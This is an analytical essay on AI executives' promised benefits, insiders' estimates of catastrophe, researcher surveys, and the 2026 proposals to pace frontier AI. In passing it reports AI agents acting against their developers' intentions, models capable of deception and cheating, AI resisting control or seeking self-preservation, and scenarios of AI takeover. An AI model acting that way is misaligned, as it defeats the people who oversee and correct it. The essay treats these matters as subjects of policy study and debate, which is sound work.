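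| Curvature (γ) | Economy grows 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Economy grows 10% a year and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones considers a γ of 2 or more the better assumption, partly because a γ of 1 would justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth. Longer lives change the answer so much because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. A lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both make a person less likely to die.

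Musk's promise of an end to work and poverty therefore justifies much less risk than Amodei's and Hassabis's promise of cures, at least for people who are already comfortable. Extra wealth is still worth a great deal to the very poor. Cures would justify the most risk, but they also depend most on slow experiments and clinical trials, so they may be among the last of the promised benefits to arrive.

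Jones also finds that caring more about the future can make people accept more risk, which seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. With infinite wealth, a halved death rate and very little discounting, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90%. The conclusions differ because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so rejecting it means all future generations live shorter lives. Bostrom assumed in 2003 that humanity could wait and still get the benefits later, in which case caring about future generations is a reason to wait.

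Jones himself says it may be best to delay AI until researchers have made it safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause to its model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, some pause is better than none in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction would be worse, so they should accept less risk than his table allows.

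### Promises as a way to gather money and support

Some critics study how these promises affect investors and politicians today. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on the sociology of expectations, which examines how forecasts about a technology change people's behavior before it exists. A promise attracts money and talent, which make the technology more likely to appear. It also makes people afraid of missing out, so they commit before anyone can check whether the promise is true.

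Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment when a product arrives and falls short. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises about transforming civilization that are so distant and vague that nobody can test them now. The vagueness lets different investors see what they want in the same promise, and lets its makers revise it after a setback. A narrowly defined technology such as insulin doesn't have this advantage, because people can test whether it works. He argues that deep hype makes AGI look unavoidable, regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the right ones to decide humanity's future.

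Several of the promises fit this account. Friar describes a cycle in which better AI brings more users, more users bring more investment, and more investment brings better AI. Altman's post about curing cancer was also a call for investment in data centers. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, is sympathetic to Altman but calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and reads his essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies describing the benefits of AI can sound like propagandists, and gave this as one reason for usually talking about risks instead. Another reason was that market forces would probably deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the size of the risks still depended on what people did.

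If an executive would promise cures whether or not they were likely, as this account suggests, the promise is not evidence that they are likely. The account also explains why so many promises leave out production, distribution and politics, since investors are paying for the discovery.

Belsunces Gonçalves studied what AGI's promoters said and did not test their forecasts, so his study can't show that the promises are false. People can raise money by saying something true. Railway promoters in the 1840s were right that railways would transform Britain, although many of their investors lost a lot of money. Belsunces Gonçalves also described AGI as lacking "technical feasibility", which was already disputable in 2025 and has become harder to defend as AI has progressed.

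Some of the promises can be tested. Amodei forecasts cures for most major diseases by 2036, and anyone will then be able to compare that forecast with the number of people who still die of cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's. "Abundance" may be too vague to test, especially when it can mean cheaper AI.

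## Why the same belief raises estimates of both catastrophe and benefit

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases, and he has also put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%. Many people at frontier labs hold a similar pair of views. Part of the reason is that AGI can cause neither benefit nor catastrophe until it exists, so a person who becomes convinced that it is close should raise their estimates of both. Holding both views therefore need not be a contradiction or a sales technique.

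### What a nearer date does to the two forecasts

Let q be the chance that AGI arrives within some period, such as the next ten years. If it does arrive, let c be the chance that it causes a catastrophe and b the chance that it brings great benefits. The forecasts for the period are then

chance of catastrophe = q · c

chance of great benefit = q · b

Suppose that if AGI arrives soon, the probability of catastrophe (c) is 0.15 and the probability of great benefits (b) is 0.6, which leaves a 0.25 probability of something less dramatic. Someone who thinks the probability of AGI arriving soon (q) is 0.1 expects a catastrophe with probability 1.5% and great benefits with probability 6%. If she sees new evidence and raises q to 0.8, her forecasts rise to 12% and 48%. She sounds more frightened and more hopeful, but she hasn't changed her mind about what AGI would do, and she still thinks great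 benefits are four times as likely as catastrophe.

This change gives her no reason to race or to stop. If B measures how good the benefits would be and C how bad the catastrophe would be, the expected value of AGI in the period is

q · (b · B − c · C)

A higher q makes this number larger or smaller but can't change its sign. If she thought AGI was worth building when it seemed remote, she should still think so when it seems close, and the same holds if she thought it wasn't. But a higher q does make preparing more valuable. Lowering c by one percentage point reduces the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points when q is 0.1, and by 0.8 points when q is 0.8.

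How much the estimate rises also depends on the period it covers. Someone who moves her expected date for AGI from 2060 to 2030 should greatly raise her estimate of the danger this decade but barely raise her estimate for the whole century, because she already expected AGI this century.

A nearer date can also change c and b themselves. It leaves less time for alignment research and lawmaking, which may raise c, and less time to arrange a fair distribution of the benefits, which may lower b. The last row of the table includes this second effect, again with invented numbers.

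| Case | q | c | b | Catastrophe | Great benefit | Odds of benefit to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is unlikely in the period | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.5% | 6% | 4 to 1 |
| AGI is likely, and the world is just as well prepared | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 12% | 48% | 4 to 1 |
| AGI is likely, and the world is less prepared | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 2 to 1 |

Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as the benefits would be good should favor AGI in the first two cases and oppose it in the third. Losing preparation time can therefore be a reason to act, but it doesn't determine which action to take. If developers can delay AGI and use the time well, the loss is a reason to slow down. If nobody can delay AGI, a careful lab might conclude that it should try to lead the race. A badly designed delay could also raise c. Choosing a policy based on the belief that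 AGI is near requires knowing how c and b depend on when AGI arrives.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known estimates of c and b are now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They told respondents to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Because respondents were told to assume that the technology arrives, their answers are estimates of c and b, not of qc and qb.

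Of those who answered, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. That figure includes anyone who gave each even a 1% chance, but many gave more. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

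These researchers thought AI could turn out well or badly, but they disagreed about how fast it should progress. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 38% chose faster, and 27% chose the current pace.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. One random group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

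Skeptics may also have refused to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* to a different complaint, that only a handful of people had answered the questions about extinction. It had assigned questions at random, and at least 95% of respondents received each of the two types that mentioned extinction. But random assignment doesn't correct for people who, like Dietterich, declined to take part. Only 15% of the researchers contacted responded, though Grace and colleagues looked for signs of a large bias and found none.

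For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. They asked what one thing about AI worried each researcher most, and did not ask for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with about 20% who named malicious use or misuse. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers treat AI as a normal technology, but their result is compatible with the earlier survey. A researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about fraud or unemployment, which she is nearly certain to see.

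About 87% of these respondents also thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier poll.

Two later panels answered narrower questions. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reproduces estimates from one of them, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland collected from experts on the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. The experts put the chance at 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. These estimates are much higher than 5% even though they cover only a few years, presumably because a disaster can be catastrophic without threatening human survival.

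Experts on the other panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2025, disagreed widely about the pace of progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter at only 30%. Alpöge proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026. The review warns that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI itself.

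### Whether the date, the danger and the benefit go together

None of these surveys reports how the three judgments are related in the same people. Grace and colleagues came closest, because many of their respondents gave both a date and a set of outcomes, but they analyzed the two separately in their main results. Their outcome question also couldn't have shown whether the same people give higher estimates of both catastrophe and benefit, because its probabilities had to add up to 100%. Anyone who gave more to extremely bad outcomes had less left for extremely good ones.

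Two rounds of the survey offer a rough test of whether a nearer date raises c. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents collectively gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, although both should have risen if losing 13 years of preparation worried them. Answers to the more direct questions about extinction hardly changed. This is weak evidence that researchers don't strongly connect the date with the danger. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and using it may have reassured some people about AI while bringing their dates forward.

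O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with different beliefs about AGI. Half of their respondents thought it was inevitable. This group was more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% compared with 1%). Because 95% of the believers named some other worry, those who named these risks and those who wanted speed may be mostly different people, unlike the insiders, who combine fear and haste. Respondents could also think AGI was inevitable without thinking it was near.

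*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a much smaller survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who feared catastrophe and those who wanted AGI soon were clearly different people. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, that talk of catastrophe was overblown, and that developers should build AGI soon. Others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and they tended to want AGI later or never.

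Part of this split concerns knowledge. About 63% of the experts had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like power and self-preservation. The least concerned people knew the least about such ideas. Another part of the split concerns how close AGI is. On a five-point scale, safety researchers' average agreement that existing methods could produce AGI was 3.6, compared with 2.4 for academics and 2.3 for people in industry. Safety researchers also disagreed most strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, so in this group a higher q went with a higher c. But the sample contained only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, and Field collected the dates people wanted, not the dates they expected.

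The leaders of frontier labs don't fit neatly into Field's clusters, because they share the safety researchers' view of what AI might become and the engineers' wish to build it soon.

A survey could measure the link directly by asking people when AGI will probably arrive, and then asking them to estimate catastrophe and benefit if it arrives in 2028 and if it arrives in 2048. The first answer would give q, and the difference between the 2028 and 2048 estimates would show how much people think the extra preparation time matters.

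### The insiders' own numbers

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces his posts. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade", and said Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

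In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25%. He included misuse, conflict between states and social breakdown as well as AI that escapes control. He added that if things didn't go wrong, they would probably go extremely well.

For comparison, the table includes people outside the labs, such as Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback who left OpenAI in 2021. In *My views on "doom"* (April 2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. By November 2026 he was telling the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit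 that has warned about superintelligence for two decades and doesn't build frontier models. The remaining figures come from Scribner and from Bensinger and colleagues.

| Who | When | Estimate | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | None given | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization, from any cause involving AI |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | Ten years | AI kills all humans |
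| Coxon, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI | September 2026 | "Could" happen | To the end of the decade | AI kills everyone |
| Musk, xAI | Reported in September 2026 | About 20% | None given | Not specified |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | April 2024 | More than 50% | None given | "Existential threat" |
| Hinton | August 2026 | 10–20% | None given | Not specified |
| Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | April 2023 | 22% | None given | AI takeover |
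| Christiano | November 2026 | "High risk" | Three years | AI takeover |
| MIRI's researchers | August 2025 | They expect it | If smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade | "Unprecedented catastrophe" |

Amodei and Hubinger may agree even though their figures differ, because they were estimating different things. Amodei was estimating c, since he was describing how the technology would turn out once people developed it. Hubinger's figure has a deadline, so it is an estimate of qc. If Hubinger thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, his c must be above 12.5%, and 12.5% is inside Amodei's range. On the same assumption, Amodei would put the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 8 to 20%.

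The same conversion gives some idea of how much of the insiders' alarm comes from expecting AGI soon. Even if Hubinger were certain that AGI would arrive within ten years, his c would have to be above 10%. That minimum is close to the mean of 9% in the 2023 survey, so his expected date could explain nearly all of the difference between him and the average researcher. But it is twice the median of 5%, so Hubinger must also think that AGI would be more dangerous when it came than the typical researcher does.

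People who think AGI could be near still disagree about whether to build it. MIRI's researchers said in 2025 that they couldn't comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, which is close to what Amodei expects. They conclude that nobody should build it, because they think building it with today's methods would almost certainly lead to catastrophe.

Small differences between these numbers are not meaningful. Hinton has given estimates of both more than 50% and 10 to 20% within about two years, and he told CNN in August that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

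Many warnings about the very near future also concern harms short of extinction. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reports that both men expected frightening AI abilities within six months to a year. Amodei's example was a swarm of AI agents that takes over much of the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but a different kind from the one Hubinger forecasts.

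### Why it is unusual to see high risk and high benefit together

Most people don't judge a technology to be both high-risk and high-benefit. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) found that the more useful people thought a technology was, the safer they tended to think it was. In reality, risk and benefit are more likely to go together, because few people put up with a dangerous technology that does nothing for them.

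Two experiments suggested that people's general liking or disliking of a technology shaped their judgments of both its risks and its benefits. When participants had to answer quickly, with less time to reason, the inverse relationship between their judgments of risk and benefit became stronger. When researchers told people only that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits, many lowered their estimates of its risks.

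A person who relied on such a feeling would either favor AI and dismiss its dangers or oppose it and dismiss its promise. Insiders like Amodei do neither. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

This doesn't prove that insiders are free of the habit. An enthusiast might have a c of only 0.05, a b of 0.8 and a q of 0.8. Her forecasts are then a 4% chance of catastrophe and a 64% chance of great benefit. The more cautious person from the first example, with a c of 0.15 and a q of 0.1, forecasts 1.5% and 6%. The enthusiast gives higher numbers for both, even though she thinks catastrophe is a third as likely if AGI arrives. Her feelings about AI lower her c and raise her b, as Finucane and colleagues would expect, but her high q hides this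 by raising both forecasts.

### Whether insiders know more

The arithmetic explains why estimates of catastrophe and benefit rise together, but not why insiders hold such a high q, or why some of them also think c is high. The possible explanations could all be true, and none would show that the insiders are wrong, because people can hold a true belief for a bad reason.

Insiders work with models that the public hasn't seen, so they may be better informed. If so, outsiders who get the same access should move toward the insiders' estimates, and insiders should become calmer after good news as well as more alarmed after bad news. This explanation fits the evidence on the pace of progress. Company leaders have forecast that pace better than outsiders, and METR's staff moved toward the leaders' view after working inside Anthropic.

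Nobody has run a comparable test on c or b. Insiders may even find what they see reassuring. In November 2025 Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He was worried about future models, which he can't examine any more than an outsider can. Access to unreleased models is therefore a good explanation for when insiders expect AGI, but a weaker one for their fear.

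Sociologists of technology would also expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step removed, because those closest to it see its flaws and the gaps in the evidence. Amodei's wide range and Hubinger's open-ended "more than 10%" fit that expectation.

### Who joins, and what they hear when they get there

Coxon's story suggests that belief can come before the job. According to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), he was still at school when he came across Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic likewise started their companies because they already thought AGI might be both wonderful and terrible. People who expect AI to be a modest office tool have less reason to apply for jobs at these companies.

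Selection of this kind can be very strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Some of the gap may reflect advances in AI since 2023 and the poll's instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, but much of it is probably due to who chose to attend.

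How much these people had already read or heard about the subject made no significant difference to their estimates before the talk. This is relevant to Field's finding that the least worried experts were the least familiar with safety research. Reading about the dangers may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read about them.

A lab could test whether selection or inside information explains the pattern by recording applicants' estimates before making any job offers, then asking the same people again two years later. If selection explains it, recruits would arrive with high estimates and rejected applicants would keep theirs. If inside information explains it, recruits' estimates would change after they joined and rejected applicants' estimates would not.

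Colleagues may then draw one another toward similar views. After an hour of talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered theirs. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimates, and both lowered them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure to report higher numbers, although the poll was anonymous. Hearing the arguments was also a good reason to change one's mind, so the study doesn't show how much of the shift was conformity. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the book and gave the talk.

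AI researchers may not realize how much they disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. In the 2023 survey, only 10% of respondents thought their own date differed a lot from the typical researcher's, although the answers were decades apart. In a lab where nearly everyone expects AGI soon, people could easily mistake their colleagues' opinion for the view of the whole field. Amodei has complained of people who think about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way".

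If conformity made insiders exaggerate the danger, they should give lower numbers in private than in public. But Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose moderate language for the press, and that "I hear the same people express fear privately". This is one man's account, and he had just resigned in protest. An anonymous poll of lab staff would be better evidence, especially if a random half of them saw their colleagues' average answer before giving their own. The more this moved their answers toward the average, compared with the other half's, the more of the pattern conformity could explain.

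### Money and importance

Lab employees often own shares in their employers, and Anthropic has filed to sell its shares to the public. Investors will pay more for a company if they think AGI is close and will be enormously useful, so financial interest should push insiders toward a high q and a high b. Its effect on c is less clear. Cynics say that frightening claims are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful, but a reputation for endangering everyone also invites regulation, lawsuits and resignations.

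The limited evidence suggests that people who work on AI commercially fear it less. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. In Field's sample, people in industry agreed more than academics did that catastrophic risks are overstated, though there were fewer than twenty of them. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted Amodei as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. If he is right, commercial incentives led companies to understate c in public. Those incentives may also lead individuals to settle on a c just low enough for them to stay in their jobs.

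If a financial stake inflates insiders' estimates, those estimates should fall when insiders leave and give up their shares. According to Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, Coxon gave up stock options in Anthropic and became more outspoken about the danger. Winnerman writes for a partisan newsletter, and one resignation is weak evidence, since the most frightened people are the most likely to quit. It would be more informative to follow many employees, including those who stay, and see whether they predict later dates for AGI after selling their shares.

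The remaining explanation is that people like to feel their work matters. Insiders have little financial reason to exaggerate the danger, and a general liking for AI would lead them to play it down. A wish to be important could raise q, c and b together, because either salvation or extinction would make their job the most consequential in history. Amodei's January 2026 essay conveys some of this sense of importance. He wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", and called the transition a rite of passage that would test the whole species.

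Grand language is poor evidence that researchers need to feel important, because it would also be appropriate if AGI really were about to arrive. One test would be to compare researchers with lab employees whose work has little to do with AGI, such as accountants and lawyers. These employees hear much of the same news and may own similar shares, but they have less of their identity at stake. If they gave much lower estimates of both catastrophe and benefit, that would suggest that a sense of importance was inflating the researchers' estimates, while similar estimates would count against this explanation. The explanation also predicts that a researcher who moves to an unrelated field will lower both estimates, even if she keeps up with the evidence.

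## How the same belief became a case for slowing down

In February 2025, after an AI summit in Paris, Amodei said in a statement published by Anthropic that he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. He concluded that democracies had to lead in AI. In September 2026, he wrote that the labs had to slow down. He still thought powerful AI was close and expected it to cure diseases.

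### From an option to a speed limit

In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called mainly for testing frontier models. He compared them to airplanes and proposed that the government be able to block the release of unsafe models. He thought stricter rules might become necessary, perhaps soon, but didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves". The same month, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

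A group of 1,171 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short open letter, on July 28, 2026. They wrote that the leading labs might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" that automation. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter.

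The signatories wanted the means to slow down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this is why so many people could sign. One OpenAI signatory thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development, while another opposed stopping at all. A third signatory had once wished that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder to find.

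In a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by that evening. These shares are a poor measure of staff opinion because the organizers seem to have focused on senior people. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, so it wasn't a revolt against management.

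By early September, some people wanted AI development to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the labs to work together. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic, warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives.

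Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on September 12. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

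Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after Amodei's essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. It was easy for the four to agree quickly because Amodei had not yet said how much anyone should slow down.

President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 29, however, the labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors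 can check whether a lab keeps its commitments, which would slow the lab down only if it had committed to going slower.

### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

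Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but few compared with the roughly 16,000 people who work at the two companies. Worried employees also have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a reporter, and nobody has published a count of how many share the view. The report gained some support six days later, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its releases and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

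### The proposals of November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace frontier AI development as a whole. Labs would have to assess models they use only internally as well as models they sell. Parekh observes that a government agency could block a training run, not just a release, which comes close to requiring a license to train.

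The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. A 90-day wait allows at most four new models a year that are each built with the help of the last. A 60-day wait allows six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself allows 26. Such a rule has little effect unless development speeds up. A 90-day wait makes a six-month round of development one and a half times as long, but if AI has cut the round to one month, the same wait makes it four times as long. The rule doesn't limit how much better each model can be than the last, though, and older models can continue the research during the wait.

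In September, Amodei considered two ways to slow the frontier as a whole. Governments could limit the computing power that labs use to make models more capable, or they could block any model above a certain level of capability that lacked matching safeguards. By November he preferred the second, because it rewards labs for making their models safer.

Hours later Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. They wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI therefore wants limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each one. The proposal goes further than Amodei in one respect, since it treats a large gap in ability between AI and people as dangerous even if alignment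 succeeds.

OpenAI's proposal is much weaker on enforcement. Parekh points out that it included no role for government, no waiting period and no penalty. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes described OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if labs do adopt a fixed threshold, but a limit is weak if the companies it applies to can agree to raise it.

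Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, Pachocki's measure of how well a model predicts text. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes.

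OpenAI's record supports Kaplan, because a limit based on perplexity would have counted almost three years of large improvements, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, as no progress. Pachocki's measure is still useful because it tracks the part of training that has recently sped up, but a lab could stay under the limit and keep improving its models by other means.

### Which premises changed

Amodei's most important change of mind is that he now sees a use for extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or cheating. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that matter, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

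The value of a delay depends heavily on how fast safety work progresses. In Bostrom's model, the same risk can justify no delay if that work is very slow and a delay of years if it is faster. Someone who favored speed in 2023 because safety research seemed nearly stuck can consistently favor delay now if they think it is moving fast. A case for delay also follows from Anthropic's original reason for being at the frontier. If safety researchers need the strongest models to learn anything, they need time to study those models once they have them.

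Amodei's explanation is more convincing for laboratory research than for politics. The people who called for a pause in 2023 wanted labs and outside experts to use it to write shared safety rules and set up independent audits. Nobody needed a stronger model to begin that work, and Amodei is now urgently asking for much of it. He argued in the June essay that rules written before the risks were clear might have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. That may be true of detailed technical standards, but it is a poor reason not to have built an agency that could write them later.

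The argument that stronger models make safety research more productive could also justify racing ahead for another year and slowing down then, when labs could learn even more. Amodei's case for slowing down now rests on two developments that he says convinced him. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, which METR's later estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic supports. This trend might leave no good moment to slow down later. The second was a serious incident in July in which OpenAI's agents acted against their developers' intentions, which made him fear that more capable agents could soon do far worse.

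The July letter also revised the premise that "nobody can stop it," which OpenAI's founders had treated as a fact. The signatories described a shortage of tools, such as ways to verify that a rival has also slowed down, and people can build tools. On this view, each lab races because the others do, and would prefer that all of them went slower. That makes "somebody will build it anyway" a problem to work on rather than a reason to hurry, though it doesn't show that a slowdown is achievable.

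### What Amodei did not change

In the November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely.

Amodei's concern about authoritarian states limits how much he can slow down. In the September essay he wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as US companies' lead over China allows, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He also hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment. If Parekh is right that the lead is three to six months, labs in democracies could gain at most six months by using all of it, which is half of the shorter delay Amodei wants.

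The rest would have to come from lengthening the lead or from an agreement with China. Amodei supports both, through export controls on chips and international talks. He applauds the hotline that the US and China have set up for reporting AI incidents, but it falls far short of an agreement on the pace of development. His chip policy may also make an agreement harder to reach, because China would have to accept limits while the US tries to keep it behind.

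### Those who wanted to stop from the start

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. The signatories wrote that powerful AI should be developed only when people were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. In the text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, they added that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". According to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, more than 30,000 people signed and the labs ignored them. Musk was one of the signatories, and he started xAI that July.

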